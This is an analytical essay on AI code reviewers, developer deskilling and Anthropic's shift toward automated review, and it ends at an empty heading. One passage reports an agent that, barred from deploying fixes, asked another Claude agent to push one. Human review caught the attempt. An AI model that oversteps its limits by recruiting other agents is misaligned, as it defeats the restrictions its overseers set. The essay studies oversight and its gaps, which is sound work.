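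The AI reviewer therefore found nearly two-thirds of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed in well-maintained projects, which is strong evidence for using one as a second reader. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs in the benchmark, by adding the AI's catches to everything the human reviewers had found without its help. The real total would be lower if people search less once they have seen an AI review. The 50% for human reviewers also reflects how the researchers assembled the benchmark and is not a measured detection rate, and the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

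Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project and were not visible in the changed lines alone. The models' training on the public projects, including later bug fixes, may also explain some of the gap.

AI reviewers do less well when they have to decide whether to accept a change. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company with an AI code review product, had three Claude 5.5 models judge 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All the changes passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a manual check. The models accepted between 45% and 51% of the wrong changes at the highest of three effort settings, and between 65% and 78% at the lowest. They were much better at recognising correct changes, which they rejected in only 27 of 315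 reviews.

These acceptance rates may make the models look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checked. The task was also harder than Yang's in one respect, since a reviewer that can list five concerns has more chances to mention the real bug than one that must decide whether to block the change. A team that relies on an AI reviewer alone to approve changes needs that decision to be correct, so the figures from Shen and colleagues are more relevant to it.

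People and AI reviewers also notice different kinds of problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared their comments on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Formatting accounted for 19% of the AI reviewers' comments and 3% of the humans', while missing content accounted for 5% and 25%. In 109 of 139 cases where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. Instruction files are an unusual test because no program can check whether a rule ought to exist, but programs can't check many design decisions either. In Yang's data, too, people were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

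AI comments take up reviewers' time whether or not they are useful, so an AI reviewer meant to relieve a team's reviewers can give them more to read. In the *Level Up!* survey, 53% of developers reported overly long or complex comments and 39% reported too many. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at companies using automated review, in which developers acted on many of the comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

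### Why shared blind spots matter

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often they catch what the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the errors that got past the first, so 4% of all errors escape both. If they miss the same errors, 20% escape and the second reviewer adds nothing. The table applies this invented example to 1,000 errors.

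| How the misses are related | Missed by the first reviewer | Of these, caught by the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 160 | 40 (4%) |
| Half the errors are hard, and both reviewers miss 40% of those and none of the others | 200 | 120 | 80 (8%) |
| Identical | 200 | 0 | 200 (20%) |

In the middle row, the reviewers don't influence each other and share no particular weakness, but twice as many errors escape as in the first row because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Multiplying two miss rates therefore usually underestimates how many errors escape, even when the reviewers work separately.

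AI reviewers seem to find and miss largely the same bugs. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol review each change three separate times, and an agent then combined the reviews. A single review found 49.0% of the bugs that had escaped human reviewers. Three independent reviews at that rate would together find 87% (1 − 0.51³), but the combined review found only 53.6%. Using three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did no better, finding 52.8%.

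The shared misses are only part of the explanation, because the combining agent may also have dropped some correct findings or ranked them below the top five. But even with ten comments allowed, the combined reviews found only 58.0% of the bugs with one model and 56.0% with three. Buying a reviewer from a different company evidently does not guarantee independent judgement.

Models can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models accepted this without checking whether it did. Repeating a review can also repeat a mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment with planted bugs, in which a function that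 estimates interest or other rates between known points used the wrong method of calculation. All five AI reviews of the function missed this error. They objected to an assumption about sorting but still declared the function correct.

Human and AI misses also overlap, but less completely. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they had missed. The two figures would have been about the same if its misses had been independent of theirs. Still, it caught most of the bugs that the human reviewers had missed, and they caught some that it missed, so using both finds more bugs than using either alone.

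In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents reported that agents review code they wrote themselves. This can still catch slips, since a second attempt by the same model sometimes finds what the first one missed. It offers little protection against a misunderstanding of the task, such as the one about refunds in the billing function. A similar problem arises when AI companies use models to evaluate closely related ones.

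A person can supply the missing independence, but only by looking beyond the AI reviewer's comments. In the same survey, 74% of respondents said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks can expose false alarms, but they don't cover errors that the tool missed.

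## Whether developers keep the skill to supervise

Developers must be able to find faults themselves to look beyond an AI reviewer's comments, and this ability may depend partly on their programming skill. If daily work with agents weakens this skill, or stops newcomers from gaining it, d will fall even on teams that inspect every change.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also take over when something goes wrong. Handling a fault usually takes unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal. But an operator who has spent months watching a machine do the work has had little practice. The more reliable the machine, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated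 systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is mainly an argument and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Software also differs from a chemical plant because a developer can usually take an afternoon to understand a fault. Reviewing an agent's code is a kind of practice too, since people who do it all day may read more code than they used to. But Bainbridge held that knowledge of how a system behaves develops only through use and feedback, and a reviewer who misses a silent defect may never get that feedback.

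### Different ways to lack the skill

Suppose nobody on a team notices that the billing function ignores refunds. One engineer used to track down faults like this but is out of practice and needs to do it more often. A newer colleague never learned how, because an agent has always done it, and needs teaching. Another engineer is good at debugging but doesn't know how the company records refunds, because an agent built that part of the system, and only needs to study it.

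Bainbridge noted that people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Former manual operators ran many of the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. Operators also kept a mental picture of what the plant was doing, and some came in up to half an hour before a shift to build it. An engineer's picture of a codebase similarly goes out of date when agents change the code faster than anyone reads it.

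### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. All had learned early on to fly without automation and to navigate by radio beacons. Only two still sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. None still practised navigating by beacons alone.

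The pilots could still fly well by hand. On the way to the airport with both aids off, they kept to their assigned course 47 times out of 48. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which keeps track of where the aircraft is and what comes next. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in a beacon, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot must land or abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

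The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual computer warnings. When an altimeter gave false readings, every pilot remarked that something was wrong. Eleven checked it against the other altimeters, and seven of them still strayed from their assigned altitude. All five who didn't check also strayed. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling readings handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

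Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment can't show that they had ever been better. Casner and colleagues therefore compare their results with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had kept their skill at the controls, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

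Following along with the automation might preserve these mental skills. In the 2014 experiment, the more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56). However, drifting thoughts could also cause errors during a flight even if the pilot's skills are intact. These results should worry developers more than the good hand-flying should reassure them, because supervising an agent is mostly keeping track of what it does and diagnosing faults.

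### Doctors before and after AI

Research on colonoscopy provides the before-and-after comparison that the pilot study lacked. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, which they used on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months or so before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients on days without AI in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

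AI may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which we would expect if their earlier rates were partly due to luck.

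Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, which was lower than their earlier rate without it. The AI may have made up for only half of a real loss of performance, but a change in the patients would also explain why the later rates with and without AI were both lower than before. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed.

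Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when they had to work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it.

A later trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also did not find more polyps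 with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline may have been temporary. Developers are more like the Polish doctors, because they keep using agents while they supervise them. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors who also kept using AI. Those who started with high detection rates got better at colonoscopies without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

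### Learning a programming library with AI

The best evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill comes from a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In the trial, 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and everyone could search the web. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

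Participants who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had not averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users were not significantly faster, so on average they learned less without clearly saving time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. The median participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that much of the learning came from resolving errors independently. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so the problem is not limited to beginners.

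Recordings of the sessions showed large differences in how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
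| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The two people with the highest scores delegated the coding, like those who averaged 39%, but spent a few more minutes asking about the result. This suggests that people can delegate and still learn, but two people are weak evidence. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or known more to begin with, and those who kept asking for help with debugging may have been struggling anyway.

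The trial measured what people knew about one library, Trio, within about an hour. The researchers had told participants to work as fast as possible, and the participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Someone who needed it for a job might catch up later. On the other hand, the assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they leave people less to do, but the trial didn't test this.

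AI can sometimes help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in later procedures than those who had learned without it. The study included only six doctors, but there is a plausible reason its result differs from the coding trial's: an AI system that marks a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, whereas a coding assistant can finish the task without the learner looking at the code.

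### How much expertise an agent's user needs

Developers may not need all the skills they are losing, depending on which decisions they still make. Anthropic estimated from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as what code to write.

In that study, success was associated with expertise in the task, which did not have to include programming. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to follow. In sessions that produced code, users in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Users with moderate knowledge of the task got most of the benefit of expertise.

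Expertise also helped when sessions ran into errors, failed tests or similar problems, which is when Bainbridge would expect it to matter. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5–7% for the other groups.

But a session could count as a verified success because the accountant's script produced the right totals, even if the script also left customers' records open to anyone. A programmer might notice the problem and an accountant might not, yet their success rates would look the same.

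The share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. This partly reflects growth in other uses, such as data analysis and writing. But if agents also leave developers with fewer bugs to fix, developers get less practice at debugging. That is the skill on which AI users in the Trio experiment fell furthest behind.

### What developers stop thinking about in advance

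A developer can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini agent. The tasks raised security issues but didn't mention them. None of the developers asked for any security measures in their first prompt, even though they had just been talking about the subject. (One passage in the paper puts the number at 12 of the 14.)

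Only two of the developers discovered a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One was building a feature for updating user profiles. The instructions called for a function that accepts a user ID, and the agent wrote one that didn't verify the ID, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The developer noticed this immediately. The other developer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it identified one the developer hadn't considered, which was that attackers could flood the service with traffic.

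Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. This makes sense, because a developer writing the profile function by hand has to decide where the user's ID comes from, which may prompt them to ask whether the source is trustworthy. When an agent writes the function, it makes that decision, so security depends on the review, when the developer may be short of time and the code already appears to work.

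The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that these developers would have thought about security earlier on their own. Nothing depended on the results of their work either, and one developer who was satisfied with the agent's code said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at his job.

Bappy and colleagues also found that developers who started their careers before AI tools were common did not reliably do better than those who started later. With only two successes, the study could hardly have detected a difference. The groups may not have been very distinct either. The "pre-AI" developers were supposed to have started before 2022, but three of the six had only two or three years' experience when the study began in late 2025.

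### Does supervision simply move to a higher level?

Programmers have given up skills before without losing control of their software. They once wrote much of it in assembly language, which spells out the processor's instructions. Compilers now produce those instructions from languages that are easier to read, and most programmers never look at the result. By this argument, being unable to read ordinary code will eventually matter just as little, because developers will supervise requirements, designs and results instead. The way users and Claude divide decisions in Claude Code sessions suggests that many users already work this way.

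This argument is clearly right that few people need to memorise a library's exact syntax when an agent can supply it, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for that reason. But a compiler's output is safe to ignore because the compiler has two properties that an agent lacks.

The definition of a programming language fixes what each statement means, so if the source code subtracts refunds, the compiled program must subtract them too. If it doesn't, the compiler has a bug, and a programmer can prove it from the definition. A request to an agent for "a function that calculates the member's balance" is much less specific. It leaves open how to treat a pending refund or one that exceeds the original charge. The agent has to choose, and the developer won't know what it chose without testing the function or reading the code. The profile function had the same problem,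 because the request didn't specify who was allowed to change a profile.

Compilers are also repeatable. The same source code, compiler and settings normally produce a program that behaves the same way. An agent may write different code each time it gets the same request, so a developer who checks one version learns little about the next. Making the output exactly repeatable would not fully solve this, because a slight rewording of the request could still change a decision somewhere else in the program.

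Teams that use a compiler keep the source code and regenerate the machine instructions when needed. When an agent writes the code, they have to keep its output, because the request alone would not reliably reproduce it. That code is then the only complete record of what the agent decided, and a developer who can't read it depends on tests and the agent's description.

People who defend the higher-level view could instead compare developers to managers. Managers direct programmers without reading their code, even though programmers' behavior is neither specified nor repeatable. But managers can rely on other skilled people to review the work. That review becomes unreliable if the reviewers also lose their skill, or if the team replaces them with models that tend to miss the same mistakes as the code's author.

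Bainbridge was sceptical of supervision at a higher level. When a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". This is too pessimistic for much of software, where checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Anyone who knows that an approved charge and an equal refund should cancel out can test the billing function in a minute without understanding how it works. Developers could go further by writing a precise specification and having a proof checker confirm that the code satisfies it, which would make an agent much more like a compiler.

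Somebody still has to think of cases such as refunds, so the most important skill may be knowing what could go wrong. Developers have traditionally gained much of that knowledge by writing code and fixing it when it broke. Perhaps they can learn it equally well by studying failures and questioning agents about their work, as the two best performers in the Trio experiment did on a small scale.

### The missing long-term study

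No long-term study appears to have measured whether experienced engineers at AI labs get worse at finding errors as agents take over their coding. But some of Anthropic's staff worry about this "paradox of supervision" in their own work. Shen and Tamkin call for research that follows people's skills over months or years.

Such a study could ask the same engineers every six months to find planted defects without AI, using new code of similar difficulty each time. Some of the code should come from projects none of them know and some from their company's codebase. If they got worse only on their company's codebase, they would have lost track of the system, and reading it might be enough to fix the problem. If they got worse on both, they would probably be losing the skill itself. Researchers would also need to compare engineers who delegate a lot with similar engineers who delegate little, which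 may be difficult at a company where almost everyone uses agents.

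## What AI labs report about their own engineers

Anthropic has studied how its own staff work with Claude, but not how well they find defects. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Its best models were then Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. It published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025).

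Anthropic's engineers have handed over much more of their work to AI systems since then, and several have written about how the company now reviews code. Most of these accounts also promote products that Anthropic sells.

### What staff said in 2025

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet over half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

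Interviewees tended to give Claude tasks that were boring, easy to check or unimportant, such as throwaway research code. One said Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Delegating easily checked or unimportant tasks makes sense, because errors in them are easy to find or do little harm.

Many engineers described giving Claude harder tasks as their trust in it grew. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes they mostly knew, and now even for their daily commute. They now follow the app's directions and "just trust that it considered all options". The engineer uses Claude Code in a similar way, after starting out by asking Claude for SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not for Python, which they knew.

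This engineer started relying on Claude where they were least able to check its work. That is a good way to fill gaps in knowledge but a poor way to learn how much to trust Claude, because mistakes the engineer can't recognise look like successes. Drivers discover some bad directions when they get stuck in traffic, but a software defect may give an engineer no sign that anything is wrong.

Other interviewees preferred to use Claude on work they understood well enough to judge. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

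Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the same coding skills that heavy use may erode. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One interviewee worried less about losing the skills than about becoming unable to use AI safely for important tasks. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it. Another interviewee said their engineering skills were definitely declining but could come back if needed. These are only impressions, since nobody measured the engineers' skills.

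Staff also took fewer questions to colleagues. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. About half reported no change in how their team collaborated, but a senior engineer found it sad that junior staff asked for help less often. The engineer acknowledged that junior staff got better answers and learned faster. Colleagues also provide information that doesn't depend on the agent. If an engineer asks Claude how the billing system works and then asks it to change the system, the same misunderstanding can affect both the explanation and the change.

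### What the transcripts add

Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the tasks became somewhat more complex.

Anthropic's figures show that people gave Claude less input, and Anthropic concludes that Claude needed less oversight. People may have given less input because they had less to correct, but they may also have noticed fewer of its mistakes or learned to write fuller instructions at the start.

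In interviews, people consistently said they kept high-level design for themselves, but the share of transcripts involving design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. They may have discussed designs with Claude while still making the decisions themselves. Many also said the boundary of what they would delegate was a "moving target".

Anthropic acknowledges that its sample may be unrepresentative. It got 68 responses by posting in internal Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, so people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The answers weren't anonymous either. The first item in the study's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Employees may exaggerate the benefits of their employer's main product when the employer knows who they are. They have less reason to exaggerate their doubts about it, so the concerns about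 supervision are more credible than the productivity estimates.

### Eight times as much code

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

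If the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything that engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers are typing more code than before. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) reports that every commit (a saved set of changes) on the Claude Code team is Claude-assisted by default, and Fung recalls no exceptions in the previous four months. Anthropic's count may therefore understate Claude's share, or the remainder may include code from other automatic tools.

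Employees' own estimates of the benefit are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, which is reasonable, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

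Anthropic also reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges each session, counting it as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. An engineer who overlooks a defect doesn't correct it, so less careful checking could also raise the success rate. Better models probably account for most of the rise, given its size, but this measure can't show how much each cause contributed.

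Anthropic's evidence on code quality is mostly staff opinion. In an article, the company says there is no full consensus, but many employees think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and is now about as good. In a highlighted passage of that article, the company leaves out the disagreement and presents this view as fact.

Engineers don't have to start all of this work themselves. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu told Willison about Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's Slack channels. An engineer can tell it once to watch a channel and propose a fix for every bug report that appears. By July 2026, the internal version was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Developers in other companies told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they did much of their oversight while setting up a task. With a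 standing instruction, an engineer may do that part of the oversight only once for hundreds of tasks.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic called code review a bottleneck in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement of an AI reviewer. The company said customers had the same problem and that many of their pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Fung wrote in June that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, and that verification, review and security had become the bottlenecks.

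An engineer who spent an hour a day reading changes in 2024 would need the whole working day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Wang and two colleagues (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main shared codebase kept growing, from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

Claude writes about 90% of the code in the Claude Code team's separate repository. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, possibly the author, as long as this doesn't lead to more incidents or more changes that engineers have to undo. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they make and how long the change waits for them.

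### How Anthropic reviews code now

Before a pull request is opened on the Claude Code team, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the conversation that produced it. Once the pull request is open, the standard automated tests run again. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.

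A classifier then estimates the change's risk and sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two. Changes to some parts of the code always require a person's approval. After a change is merged, Anthropic's employees use it before the public does, and engineers can quickly switch off a feature that fails.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes similar arrangements across Anthropic. Teams can now approve their own projects if Claude judges the security risk to be low enough. Each AI code reviewer has a narrow task, which Clinton says works better than one agent trying to cover everything. A new reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people approve its comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Anthropic logs the reasons for every automated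 approval and has people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. Some entire codebases still require strict human approval.

Clinton also claims that these narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". This is doubtful if they all run on Claude. Separate instructions can direct the reviewers to different problems, but the reviewers may still misunderstand the same requirement. When Yang and colleagues ran three reviews with one model, the reviews found only slightly more bugs than a single review did.

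People still approve the most important changes. Thariq Shihipar, another member of the Claude Code team, told Willison that a designated code owner must approve any change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Wu said code owners manually review all critical changes to the core of the product, while Claude alone reviews a growing share of changes to the product's "outer layers".

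Wu says it took more than six months to reach this point. At first people reviewed everything, and the team stopped requiring human review of particular files when it found that the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". But that figure counts only the issues that someone had found, so the team and the AI reviewer could both have missed the same silent defects. Once people stop reading those files, they have fewer chances to discover such defects, so the sampled audits become more important.

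Wu said the team is working towards "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop", whereas Clinton writes that human accountability is still central. The two statements are compatible, because people can remain responsible for code without approving each change. The statements lead to different practices only when the team decides which changes a person must read.

Clinton describes an agent that investigated production failures but wasn't allowed to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked that agent, which could write code, to push a fix. Human review caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that security teams should restrict what an agent can access, including other agents, instead of relying on its instructions or on assumptions about what a model can do.

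### What the reported results measure

Before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, 16% of pull requests received substantive comments; afterward, 54% did. The low starting figure could mean that most changes were fine or that people were skimming them. If people were skimming, the AI reviewer is useful.

But the 54% is the share of pull requests that received substantive comments, and it doesn't show how many errors received no comment. A substantive comment can also be wrong, and developers can ignore a correct one. Running an automated reviewer on nearly every pull request will tend to raise the share with comments, even if people comment less than before.

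Anthropic also estimates that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so the estimate is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer. It is weaker evidence for replacing people with one, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught.

Suppose people catch 60 of every 100 bugs, and an AI reviewer catches a third of the 40 they miss. The AI would stop about 13 more bugs if it worked alongside people. If it replaced them, it would also have to catch at least 47 of their 60 (78%) to avoid letting more bugs escape than before. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' benchmark caught about 80% of the bugs that people had caught. On these figures, replacing people would make little difference to the number of escaped bugs, though it could let through more of the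 harmful ones. The 60 is an invented number, so the closeness of 78% and 80% is a coincidence.

Results on past incidents may also overstate how well a reviewer handles new ones. Wu said that the team updates its reviewer to catch the faults behind each incident, then adds those faults to a test set that later versions must pass. This is a good way to stop old failures from recurring, but the reviewer may not improve as much on unfamiliar faults.

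The team's best evidence is how often it reverted pull requests after merging them. According to Wang, the team merged over twice as many pull requests in September 2026 as in June, and the proportion it later reverted fell by over 40%. An exact doubling and a 40% fall would mean 20% more reverted pull requests (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), but because both changes were larger, the actual number may have risen or fallen.

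A lower revert rate is still a good sign, but it could have several causes other than better code. Small bug fixes from Claude Tag may need reverting less often than new features, so a larger share of them would lower the overall rate. The team also fixes some faults with a new change instead of reverting the original. Most importantly, engineers can revert only mistakes that someone has noticed, so unnoticed defects may hardly affect the figures the team uses to decide how much human review it can safely remove.

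A software developer who blogs as paddo (2026) writes in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the Claude Code team always requires human approval in certain areas, including billing. A person therefore has to approve the billing function, but they may not think to test a refund.

Clinton doesn't report how often people disagree with the automated approvals they audit. That rate would be more informative than the number of comments, particularly if the auditors reviewed each change before seeing the AI system's verdict. Even if auditors found no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen approvals, the true rate of mistakes they could detect might still be as high as about 1%. At a hypothetical 10,000 automated approvals a day, that would be up to about 100 mistakes a day.

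### When the advice comes from the seller

Anthropic often describes its own practices in material that also advertises the tools involved. In the article launching its AI reviewer, Anthropic said that approving changes was still a job for people. By November, customers could try Claude Approvals as part of Claude Ship, a set of three agents that review, look after and approve pull requests. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains how to set up the new tools. Osmani also helped write the October post about the team's own review process.

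Osmani finds this way of working more productive and enjoyable because it involves fewer interruptions. A single command has Claude open a pull request, review it, fix the problems it considers real, and watch for failed tests and comments for up to seven days. The command doesn't commit changes to files that set rules for the agent, so a person has to commit those separately. Osmani's description helps explain the product, but a good experience with it isn't evidence that users catch more errors.

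Fung suggests that engineering leaders track how quickly new staff become productive, how quickly pull requests go through, and how many commits involve Claude. A team could improve all three measures by checking its work less. But Fung also warns against confusing throughput with success and advises measuring progress on the actual problem.

To support the case for automated review, Clinton cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This shows a company can release more often without more downtime, but other factors may have contributed, and people still approved most of the pull requests.

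Anthropic decides which teams and results to describe, so the figures may not be typical of the whole company. The accounts may still be accurate. Engineers who build a tool may know its faults better than anyone, and some of these posts describe failures that a pure advertisement would have left out.

### A codebase that nobody fully understands

Wang says code review is meant to spread knowledge of the code through the team as well as catch mistakes. When fewer people read each change, the team has to spread that knowledge in some other way. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team's October post claims nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

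InfoQ's headline goes further, from not having a complete mental model to not needing one. Not having one is quite normal, since large software projects have long been too big for one person to understand in full. Shihipar had made a similar point to Willison in July, saying that nobody knows every branch of a codebase and that the code may be the only full specification a team has.

It matters more whether somebody understands each part of the code. When people wrote the code, the author of a part usually understood it, at least for a while. Fung says that asking who made a change is no longer enough, because Claude helps with every change. Engineers on the team now work out what they need to know and ask Claude. This is often quicker and may give them a better answer, but an engineer who doesn't understand that part of the code has little to check the answer against.

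This can leave people lost when something breaks. One Anthropic employee described days when everything fails for no obvious reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One quotation can't show how common this is, but the experience resembles the trouble airline pilots had in a study by Casner and colleagues when they lost the computer that kept track of the flight.

Code owners may keep enough understanding of the product's core, where mistakes are likely to do the most harm. The risk is greater at the boundaries between parts. A change to an outer layer can seem harmless by itself but break an assumption in the core, and the core's owner may never see the change because it doesn't touch their files. Clinton recognises this kind of problem and says Anthropic is introducing continuous AI scans of its test environment to look for incorrect assumptions between services.

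The October post also describes problems with the review process. InfoQ reports that the AI reviewer mostly reviewed existing code instead of the proposed change. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's summary also reports that the team says it still lacks a certain control, but the summary doesn't name it.

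### Practitioners' responses

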